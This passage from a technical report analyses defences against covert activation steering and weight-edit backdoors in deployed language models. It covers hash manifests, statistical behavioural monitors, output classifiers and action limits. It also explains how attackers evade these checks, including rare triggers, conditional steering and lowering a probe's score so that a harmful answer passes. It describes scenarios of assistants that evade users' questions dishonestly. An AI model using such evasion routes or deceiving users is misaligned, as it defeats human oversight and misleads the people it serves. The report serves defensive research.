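Some attackers may still prefer to change the checkpoint, because the altered model works on any machine that loads it and they don't need access to the server. Zeng and colleagues summarise one such attack, SteerEdit (Yin and colleagues, 2026), which turns a steering effect into an edit of feed-forward weights. When a harmful request contains a trigger, the edited weights push the activations in a direction that suppresses refusal.

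SteerEdit limits the effect on ordinary requests with a null-space constraint. It looks for an edit that gives $\Delta W\,x = 0$, at least approximately, for ordinary inputs $x$. The toy edit meets this condition for the input $(0.8, -0.6)$, because that input is at right angles to $d$. The edited matrix therefore gives the same output as the original for this input, even though all four matrix entries are different.

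A tester who sends only ordinary requests could miss such an edit for the same reason. But comparing hashes would reveal it whatever inputs the tester tries, because the stored weights have changed, and subtracting the original weights shows where. An attacker who edits the weights doesn't need to tamper with the server, but weight checks can detect the edit, whereas they can't detect steering.

Comparing hashes or weights only helps a defender who has a trusted reference. If the attacker publishes an altered checkpoint as a new model and signs it, the hashes in the manifest will match the altered files. To compare weights, the user needs the base model and has to decide whether the differences look like ordinary fine-tuning.

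Each neuron that Lazarus rewrites adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when a condition is met. Conditional steering does the same with a separate program. The important difference for a defender is that Lazarus stores both the direction and the condition in the checkpoint.

### Hashing vectors, code and configuration

Operators can also hash the other files that affect an answer. Suiche recommends vector files partly because an operator can compare, sign and version them, and can undo the steering by deleting the file. If someone replaces an approved vector, its hash changes, just as a checkpoint's would.

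A vector's effect depends on how the software uses it, so checking the vector file alone isn't enough. Suiche packaged the same direction, with identical numbers, as a removal vector and as a low-rank adapter, a small file that changes how a matrix behaves without rewriting it. Of 33 requests of increasing severity, the model fulfilled 81.8% with neither, 100% with the removal vector, and 63.6% with the adapter.

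Strength matters as much, because a strength of 1 removes the direction but 2 reverses it, so that $h' \cdot d$ becomes $-(h \cdot d)$. At strength 2, Suiche's model refused harmless requests, such as one about repotting a houseplant, while its factual knowledge stayed intact. An attacker could make this change by editing one digit in a configuration file, and the hashes of the checkpoint and the vector file would both still match.

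The serving code can also change what a steering file does. The control vectors built into llama.cpp work by addition, so a file designed for removal would push the model towards the property it was meant to remove, without producing an error. In a test on a tiny model, Suiche found that applying the same file by addition instead of removal changed some token scores by up to 5.13. A rise of that size multiplies a token's odds against a token whose score is unchanged by about 170.

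A useful manifest therefore has to cover the vector, its strength, the layers and positions where it applies, the operation used, and the exact version of the serving code. It should also cover any adapters, sparse autoencoders and computation graphs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly argues that integrity protection should extend from development through deployment and include the systems around the model.

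A manifest like this would expose many of the ways an unauthorised vector can reach a running model, because they require an attacker to alter an approved file or add an unlisted one. But file hashes can't cover vectors that arrive with individual requests, or changes an attacker makes in the process's memory. This is one reason Banerjee and Aarne also want tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. Hardware attestation can give stronger evidence of which code the server loaded, but it also has gaps.

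### Files that were malicious when signed

Even with a complete manifest, verification can show who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not that it was safe when it was signed. Zeng and colleagues make this point about provenance records in general, including C2PA, a format originally for authenticating media that now also covers models and their training data.

A steering plugin that secretly promotes a brand will pass a signature check if its publisher signed it with the brand vector inside, and so will a signed vector computed from a poisoned dataset. The signature is still evidence of who approved the file, which can help investigators once someone has noticed the harm. It also lets an operator find and remove other files from the same signer.

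Insiders with permission to approve releases can use their employer's signing process in the same way. A second reviewer makes this harder only if they test what the vector does rather than just confirm its hash.

Customers of a dishonest provider have the least protection. The provider can choose a steering vector, add it to the approved configuration and sign the whole manifest. No file changes after signing, so the provider can truthfully report that its integrity checks passed.

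## What behavioural monitoring can detect

Steering leaves the stored files unchanged, but it is useful to an attacker only if it changes some of the model's answers. Behavioural monitoring looks for those changes by comparing the deployed system's outputs, in tests or normal use, with what the approved system would have produced. It requires no access to the weights or activations, so operators, customers and outside auditors can all do it.

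### How a monitor works

The operator starts with a reference run of the approved checkpoint on trusted equipment, using the approved system prompt, sampling settings and any authorised steering vectors. The model's answers to a set of prompts form the baseline. A customer who doesn't have the weights can instead record the service's answers and look for later changes. But if someone was already steering the model when the recording began, the baseline will include the effects of that steering.

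The monitor then sends prompts to the deployed system. Some prompts stay the same every time, so that a change in the answers can't come from a change in the prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set for every service it tracks and keeps the set after a service changes. An attacker who learns the fixed prompts can turn steering off for them, so the monitor also needs rotating prompts that are drawn from a large pool and look like ordinary requests.

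Both sets should cover behaviours an attacker might want to change, such as refusals, code and product advice. For product advice, Camargo suggests asking the model many times to compare brand A with brand B, and B with A, to see whether it favours one regardless of order.

Artificial prompts may still miss the trigger because an attacker can avoid them. But a trigger has to occur in real requests to affect real users, so the operator can also take a random sample of live traffic, remove private details, and send the same requests through the reference run.

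Next, the monitor has to turn answers into numbers, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The scoring method affects what the monitor can detect. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, August 2026) reported that a keyword detector caught 43.8% of reasoning texts from MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, but only 21.9% when the model was steered to conceal its hidden instructions. The share flagged by an AI monitor that judged the meaning of the same texts fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

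The operator also needs a threshold, because untampered servers don't always give identical answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. Small rounding differences can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on that choice. The operator should measure how much the score varies between several trusted servers and set the threshold above that variation.

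When the score crosses the threshold, the operator repeats the test with new prompts to rule out chance. If the difference persists, the operator should save the server's logs and memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart can erase a steering vector that exists only in memory. The operator can then move users to a clean server and look for the cause. Users may receive bad answers before this kind of monitor raises an alarm, whereas an external guardrail can block a bad answer before the user receives it.

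### How many prompts a monitor needs

Two error rates determine the size of a test. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the power is the chance of an alarm when something has. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per system is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

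Here $p_1$ is the rate in the reference run and $p_2$ is the rate in the deployed system. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power.

Suppose the reference run refuses 95% of harmful requests and steering lowers this to 85%. The formula gives about 140 prompts for each system, which is easy to run. If steering lowers the rate only to 94%, the number rises to about 8,150, because the difference is a tenth as large and the formula divides by its square.

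An attacker can make steering harder to detect by applying it less often. If a vector that lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 85% acts on only one request in ten, the overall refusal rate is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 85\% = 94\%$. The attack is just as strong on the requests it affects, but a monitor that tracks only the average needs almost 60 times as many prompts to detect it as when every request is steered.

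A monitor needs very few questions if they are about the right subject. The brand-promoting plugin built by Yan and colleagues raised the average share of consumer answers that mention the brand from 33% to 82%. By the same formula, 12 consumer questions per system would be enough to detect such a rise. The operator wouldn't know which brand to count, but could count 100 brands and divide the significance level by 100 to limit false alarms. That would raise the number of questions to only about 30 per system. These figures are rough because the approximation is poor for such small samples, but they suggest that the difficulty is thinking of the right behaviour to test.

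Rare triggers are harder. If steering acts on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random tests include at least one steered prompt is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a trigger affects 1 prompt in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including an affected one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. An operator who reviews 1,000 live requests a day would need a month to review that many, even if the attacker steers the model throughout.

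The monitor also has to recognise a steered answer when it gets one. Instructions for a dangerous task would stand out, but a brand name wouldn't, because the unsteered models already mentioned the brand in a third of their answers. Detecting a rare trigger for product placement could therefore take many times 30,000 random tests.

Another problem is that false alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* addresses this with e-values, which let a monitor add up evidence over time and stop whenever it has enough.

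An e-value works like a running score that starts at 1. After each prompt, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. To detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 85%, the factor can be $0.15/0.05 = 3$ when the model complies and $0.85/0.95 \approx 0.895$ when it refuses. If the true rate is still 95%, the average factor is $0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 0.895 = 1$, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate has fallen to 85%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 50 prompts on average. This is fewer than 140 mainly because the calculation assumes that the operator already knows the reference rate exactly.

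### Model Equality Testing

Counting refusals or brand names reveals only the changes that someone thought to look for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the full text of answers from the deployed system and a reference system. The test needs only several answers to each prompt from both systems.

The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). Let $k(y, y')$ be this count for answers $y$ and $y'$. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within each system with similarity between them:

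$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{dep, dep}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref, dep}}$$

Each $\overline{k}$ is an average over pairs of answers, either two from the reference, two from the deployed system, or one from each. If two answers from the same system match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different systems match at only 9, the statistic is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. It would be about zero if both systems produced the same distribution of text.

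To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, asking each to continue 25 Wikipedia passages for 50 tokens. With an average of 10 continuations per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the models. Of these changes, watermarking is the most similar to steering because both leave the weights unchanged.

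The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages. It detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. Steering every request might likewise change answers on unrelated subjects enough for the test to detect, although Gao and colleagues did not try this.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers send requests) that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia task, one provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that would change the distribution of answers.

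Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which ran the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the samples it was given. Steering that acts only on shopping questions would leave answers about Wikipedia passages unchanged, so a test that used only those passages would miss it.

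### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

A cheating provider could notice a customer sending the same prompt ten times and answer it with the unaltered model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and taking their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They compensate for getting only one response per prompt by running a trusted local copy of the model 100 times on each prompt.

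The local copy also scores every answer. For each token, it ranks the whole vocabulary by probability and records the rank of the token the answer used. The answer's score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so unlikely wording gives a higher score. An answer whose three tokens ranked first, first and third would score $(0 + 0 + 1.10)/3 \approx 0.37$.

The test then finds where the deployed system's answer falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction $r$ between 0 and 1. If both systems are the same, every position is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of the fractions should fall in each tenth of the range. Steering that makes the wording less natural would push them towards 1. The test sorts the fractions from smallest to largest and measures how far they are from an even spread:

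$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)} - e_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest fraction, and $e_i$ is the value it would have if the fractions were evenly spread. A large $\omega^2$ means the systems probably differ.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some requests to an altered version of the model. They varied the share of altered requests from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power, or detection rate, over that range. A test whose detection rate never exceeded its false alarm rate would score about 0.05.

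| Alteration | Models | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt that removes refusals | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 to 0.13 |

The hidden prompts are the most relevant to steering because they change the model's behaviour a lot without touching its weights. The test detected them reliably. It was close to useless against 8-bit quantisation, which changes the answers very little, and it might miss a weak steering vector for the same reason.

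The rank-based test was also less sensitive to a harmless formatting fault. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged that service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the researchers had restored the space. The rank-based test flagged it in 19%. Operators who compare outputs position by position should therefore correct such formatting differences first.

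The test needs token probabilities from a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. Operators of closed models can also use it because they have the weights. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider who knows the method, and they note that such a provider could reroute prompts likely to produce unusual ranks.

### Cheaper tests from 2026

Monitoring a service every hour with hundreds of requests gets expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduce the cost by searching for prompts on which the model's two best first tokens have almost exactly the same score. They call these border inputs. At a very low temperature $T$, a tiny difference in score decides which token the model picks:

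$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z(\text{A}) - z(\text{B})}{T}\right)$$

Suppose tokens A and B start out tied, so the model picks each half the time, and something then raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, A becomes about 22,000 times as likely as B, so the model almost always picks A, and a few requests are enough to notice the change.

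The method, B3IT, sends five such prompts three times each and compares the first tokens with 50 earlier answers per prompt. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The trial counted only changes that persisted for at least four days, so it would not have counted steering that lasted a weekend.

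When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random, models favour some answers over others, and the favourites differ from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) base a test on this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

Each question produces a p-value $p_j$, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems are the same. The test combines the five with:

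$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right]$$

This formula lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, $T$ is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005. Averaging the p-values would have given about 0.4, which would not have indicated a problem.

Miao and colleagues tested an audit for secret model swaps on all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models on which they varied the number of requests, an audit with 250 requests was right more than 99.5% of the time. Such an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Changes to the system prompt or sampling settings could also set off the alarm while the model stayed the same. This sensitivity is a drawback for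 detecting model swaps but useful for detecting tampering with the serving stack.

| Test | Requests per check | Reference | Alterations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | A similar number of answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Quantisation, watermarking, fine-tuning, model swaps |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | 100 | A local copy with token probabilities, run 100 times per prompt | Quantisation, fine-tuning, model swaps, hidden system prompts |
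| B3IT | 15 | 50 earlier answers per prompt from the same service | Fine-tuning, deleted weights, random noise in the weights |
| Miao and colleagues' test | 250 | 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint | Model swaps, changed settings |

None of these studies tested activation steering, so their detection rates don't apply directly to it. A vector added to every token should change many answers, including those to border inputs and random-choice questions. Conditional steering may not change any of them. Yan and colleagues' plugin falls in between, because it applies a refusal vector to every request that isn't about shopping, which might alter the answers to these tests.

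Tools that identify a model from its answers are poor at detecting changes to it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes one such tool, LLMmap, which can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, developers often design these tools to ignore small variations, whereas a change detector should react to them. LLMmap could correctly identify a steered model without revealing that it had been steered. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* also reports that Cai and colleagues compared several output-based tests and concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

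### Three real incidents

None of the following incidents involved activation steering, but they give some idea of how people discover changes in a serving stack.

Chauvin and colleagues note that serving bugs in Claude went undetected for weeks in 2025, even though users complained and the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. One symptom, according to Karvonen and colleagues, was Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. They trace it to a fault that kept the system from choosing the most likely tokens. The fault changed how tokens were sampled without changing the model's weights.

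At the peak, a monitor that sampled 18 requests at random would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected by the bugs, assuming that the bugs struck requests independently. Recognising a bad answer was harder, since even a model without the bugs sometimes makes mistakes. Some symptoms would have been easy to count, such as Thai characters in replies to English prompts. A script to search for them takes minutes to write, but someone has to think of the symptom beforehand.

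In another case from 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 model and compared several vendors' versions with a reference version. The comparison, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, covered how the model called tools, meaning how it asked other software to do things such as run a search. Some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

This case is weaker evidence of changed behaviour with unchanged weights, because a vendor may have quantised the model to save money, which would have changed its weights. The comparison also doesn't show when the differences began, so we can't tell how long they went unnoticed. It does show the value of a reference, because a customer who used only one vendor might have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools.

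Users noticed the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 much faster, and outsiders were testing the chatbot that same week. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with modified system prompts, and they attribute these to rogue employees or bad updates.

The Grok change stood out because the same strange topic kept appearing in public, whereas Claude's faults were scattered over private conversations and looked like ordinary errors. A careful steering attack would probably be more like the Claude case, so an operator shouldn't count on users to notice it quickly.

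### Why detection doesn't identify the cause

Suppose monitoring shows that a chatbot favours one brand far more than the reference run does. Someone may have steered its activations, edited the system prompt, planted documents for it to retrieve, changed its token scores or swapped the model. Camargo argues that it is in general impossible to tell from the answers alone which of these happened, and proves this for score changes.

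Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $w$ in some context, and let $Q(w)$ be the probability that the auditor observes. The serving software can turn one into the other by adding a correction to each original score $z(w)$:

$$z'(w) = z(w) + \log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the corrected probability is proportional to:

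$$P(w) \times \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

The corrected model therefore produces exactly the probabilities $Q$. A model trained to produce $Q$ without correction would give the same probabilities, so the auditor cannot tell the two apart from their text, however many samples they collect. The proof requires only that $Q$ never uses a token to which $P$ gives zero probability.

In the toy model with "children" and "kids", for example, the original scores were (2, 1), which gave "children" a probability of 73%. Steering changed them to (5.6, 5.8), which lowered that probability to 45%. Camargo's correction instead adds $\log(0.45/0.73) \approx -0.48$ to the first original score and $\log(0.55/0.27) \approx 0.71$ to the second. The new scores, about 1.52 and 1.71, also give "children" a probability of 45%. A user who sees only the chosen words can't tell whether someone changed the activations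 or the scores.

Camargo extends the result to activation steering, hidden prompts and retrieved documents only by analogy. The full proposition doesn't hold for activations. A correction to the scores can produce any probabilities, but gpt-oss-20b computes its 201,088 scores from a vector of only 2,880 numbers, so changing that vector can't produce every combination of scores.

The proof still applies when $Q$ is whatever a steered model produces, and its formula gives a score change that makes the unsteered model produce the same thing. An auditor can therefore never prove from text alone that someone used activation steering instead of a score change. The auditor might occasionally rule steering out by showing that no vector would produce the observed probabilities, but that would require very detailed access to the model.

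The proof also assumes that the attacker can calculate the right correction for every context, which would be difficult. Real attacks leave imperfections, and Camargo accepts that timing measurements, token probabilities or controlled experiments may narrow the possibilities. Miao and colleagues find the same limit in practice, as their test can't show whether a difference comes from a model swap, retrieval, a tool or some other change in the serving stack.

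An operator controls the stack, so they can investigate the cause of an alarm directly. They can hash the checkpoint to rule out a swap, then replay the suspicious prompts while replacing one component at a time with its approved version. If the suspicious behaviour, such as a brand preference, disappears when they replace a steering plugin, the plugin is the likely source. An outside auditor has to ask the provider to run these experiments and trust the results, or obtain evidence that the provider can't easily fake, such as a token-by-token recomputation of the answer or a hardware attestation.

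## What external guardrails can block

An external guardrail works on one request at a time and can stop a bad answer or action before it does harm, whereas behavioural monitoring may need many answers before it raises an alarm. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Action limits restrict what an AI agent can do, whatever the model writes.

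### One steered request and three guardrails

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after its servers, and an attacker has added a vector that makes the model careless about security. An employee asks the agent why last night's backup failed. The input classifier correctly lets the request through because it is harmless. The classifier would give the same result if no one were steering the model.

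Input classifiers are more useful against a customer who steers a model to get past its refusals, because that customer still has to ask for something dangerous. Since steering replaces the jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), the customer may also ask openly, which makes the request easier to catch.

The agent finds that the backup program couldn't write to a folder, and it proposes a command that gives everyone full access to that folder. The output classifier checks the text of the command, whether or not steering produced it. A classifier trained to recognize instructions for making a nerve agent could have blocked them, but this command passes because administrators change folder permissions every day.

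The damage now depends on the limits on the agent's actions. If the agent's account can't change permissions, the command fails. If the agent works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real servers, the change affects only the sandbox. Network rules can stop the agent from sending files to unapproved addresses, and the company can require an employee to approve any change to permissions.

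Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends minimal permissions, sandboxes for code that agents generate, restricted outbound traffic and human approval for high-impact actions. The advice accompanies Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which is about the Lazarus attack on weights. ITPro quotes the Microsoft researchers warning that an agent will execute a planted command "with whatever access you gave it". The advice should also apply to steering, because these measures restrict an agent's commands regardless of what caused them.

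Human approval works only if the reviewer sees the exact command. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet into treating a multiplication program as addition, its explanation contained the same mistake as its answer. A steered agent might likewise describe giving everyone access to a folder as a routine repair. Reviewers who approve dozens of commands a day may also stop reading them closely.

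A chatbot without tools takes no actions that an operator could limit. The output classifier is the last automatic barrier between bad advice and the users who might follow it.

### How well output classifiers work

The strongest recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to act as separate input and output classifiers. They started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a model generate sample requests and answers from the list, then added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

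After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold, but by then the user may already have read the beginning.

In the main automated test, the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

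This test is relevant to steering because the model's own refusals had already failed against most of the attacks, and a vector that suppresses refusals would leave a model in much the same position. In a smaller comparison on requests from human testers, about 16% of attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it, so safety training contributed little to the protection. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the improvement came from the input classifier, which can't help when the prompt is ordinary, but the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed.

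Stricter thresholds catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to attack an earlier version, and in an estimated 4,720 hours none of them found a method that worked on all ten target questions. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public service.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around the original system. An attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. An attacker can also make the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request.

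That improved protection but used more compute, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Added computing cost (original = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
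|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Here, a serious weakness is a method that gets detailed answers to at least six of the eight target questions. The final system saves a lot of compute, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds only about 1% to the compute the model uses. The system blocks 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000.

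The gain in protection is less certain. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, which includes the original system's 0.019. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that, on most target questions, consistently got past the two-stage version without the probe, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

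An attacker could try to steer a model into disguising its answers. This might help a customer who knows the code and wants forbidden information, but it wouldn't help someone trying to mislead ordinary users, who would see only an odd answer. Disguising answers can also make the model less capable. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two prompt attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

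### The missing test on a steered model

All the attacks in these two studies used prompts. A search found no published test of an external guardrail on a steered model, so the benefit against steering is an inference. The inference is reasonable for openly harmful answers, because an output classifier checks the text itself, which steering doesn't necessarily disguise.

Steering experiments offer some indirect evidence that external guardrails can recognise harmful answers from a steered model. Most of these experiments count an attack as successful only if an automatic grader classifies the answer as harmful, and human reviewers in *The Rogue Scalpel* largely agreed with the grader. But grading is easier than running a guardrail, because a grader can assess the complete answer, is usually applied to requests already known to be harmful, and doesn't have to keep false alarms down to one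 in 2,000.

These experiments also do not show what happens when an innocent request gets a dangerous answer. An exchange classifier uses the request as context, so an innocent request might make the answer look safer than it is.

### Keeping the guardrail out of the attacker's reach

A guardrail protects against steering only if the attacker can't also change the guardrail. Someone who can alter the serving code may be able to turn off a classifier on the same server, raise its threshold or send answers around it. Even if nobody tampers with a classifier, it works only if the surrounding software carries out its decisions correctly. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent jailbreak of the whole system depended on this error.

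The operator can reduce this risk by running the output classifier on a separate machine with different administrators and routing every answer through it. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines. The operator can also periodically send known harmful text along the same route to confirm that the classifier still blocks it.

A steered model may not check its own answers reliably, because a vector that acts on every token also acts during the check. If the vector makes a dangerous request seem harmless enough to answer, it may make the answer seem harmless too. This is an inference, not an experimental result, and some vectors might affect writing more than judging. Running the check on an unsteered copy of the model on another machine avoids the problem but takes more resources.

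Anthropic's new system is only partly independent of the model it guards, because its probe uses that model's activations. A steering vector can therefore raise or lower the probe's score, as it can shift the harmfulness score behind a refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that their harmless-looking vectors moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones, so such vectors could well lower the probe's score. If the score falls far enough, the larger classifier never receives the exchange.

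Even when it does, the probe still has more than half the weight in the final decision:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system sends exchanges with a probe score above −5 to the classifier and blocks those with a final score above 0. A harmful answer that scores 1 on the probe and 4 on the classifier gets a final score of 2.35, so the system blocks it. If steering lowers the probe score to −4 and the classifier score stays at 4, the final score falls to −0.4 and the system allows the answer.

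Evading the probe through steering may be hard in practice. In Cunningham and colleagues' main experiments, the probe used activations from every layer, and steering a middle layer doesn't change how earlier layers process the same text. But an attacker could steer the first layer instead, or change the probe's score directly.

Steering directly manipulates a model's internal representations. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily do this, which is reasonable for prompt attacks but doesn't apply to steering. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, which makes them a good combination against jailbreaks, but someone who controls the activations can still affect the probe.

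An operator worried about steering could replace the probe in the first stage with a small separate model. The two-stage version without a probe worked this way and used about eight times as much compute as the final system, but only 28% as much as the original. The operator could use less compute by keeping the probe and also sending a random sample of all exchanges to the external classifier.

Guardrails run by a dishonest provider don't protect its customers. Customers can run their own output classifier on the answers they receive, and if they use the model in an agent, they can set the action limits on their own machines. The provider can't change the classifier or the limits by steering the model. Someone who steers an open model at home can leave the guardrails out.

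### Harm that looks acceptable

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, argue for correcting activations directly on the grounds that input and output classifiers look for malicious prompts and can't detect changes in behaviour that don't come from the user. Their criticism is right about input classifiers but too broad for output classifiers, which can recognise instructions for making a weapon even if the prompt was about gardening.

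The researchers' own scenarios strengthen the objection. In some, an assistant has made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Following a hidden system prompt, it evades the affected user's question about the review. An assurance that the review went well looks acceptable to anyone who doesn't know about the flaw. The researchers could identify such answers as dishonest because each scenario came with a record of what the assistant ought to disclose, but an output classifier in a live service would rarely have one. In other scenarios, the assistant is dismissive towards people in distress, which a classifier trained to find weapons instructions isn't designed to flag.

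Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to make models deceptive or cold, but someone could also do this by steering. The classifier would miss the dishonest answers because it lacks the facts needed to judge them. It would have the same problem if the user had asked the model to lie.

Several other kinds of harm can pass for similar reasons:

| Steered answer | Why it looks acceptable | What could expose it |
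|---|---|---|
| A one-sided account of a political dispute | Every statement in it may be true | Comparing many answers with a reference run |
| A recommendation for a favoured brand | An honest answer might recommend the same product | Counting brands over many answers |
| Slightly wrong medical or financial advice | It is fluent and mostly correct | Checking it against a trusted source |
| Code with a security flaw | It runs and does what the user asked | Security tests and an independent review |

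Lowering the filter's threshold wouldn't solve this, because models named the brand in a third of their answers even without the brand-promoting plugin. A filter that blocked every mention would block those legitimate answers too. Detecting the bias requires monitoring many answers to measure how often the brand appears.

Flawed code is easier to deal with, because the operator can test it in a sandbox before anyone uses it. The tests should come from a person or an unsteered model, since a steered model might write tests that its flawed code would pass.

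## Detecting steering from inside the model

A steering vector changes the model's activations even when a filter that reads the answer finds nothing wrong with it. A detector inside the model looks for that change. The detector can be software that reads the activations, or the model itself, if it can detect the change and report it.

### What a monitor can measure

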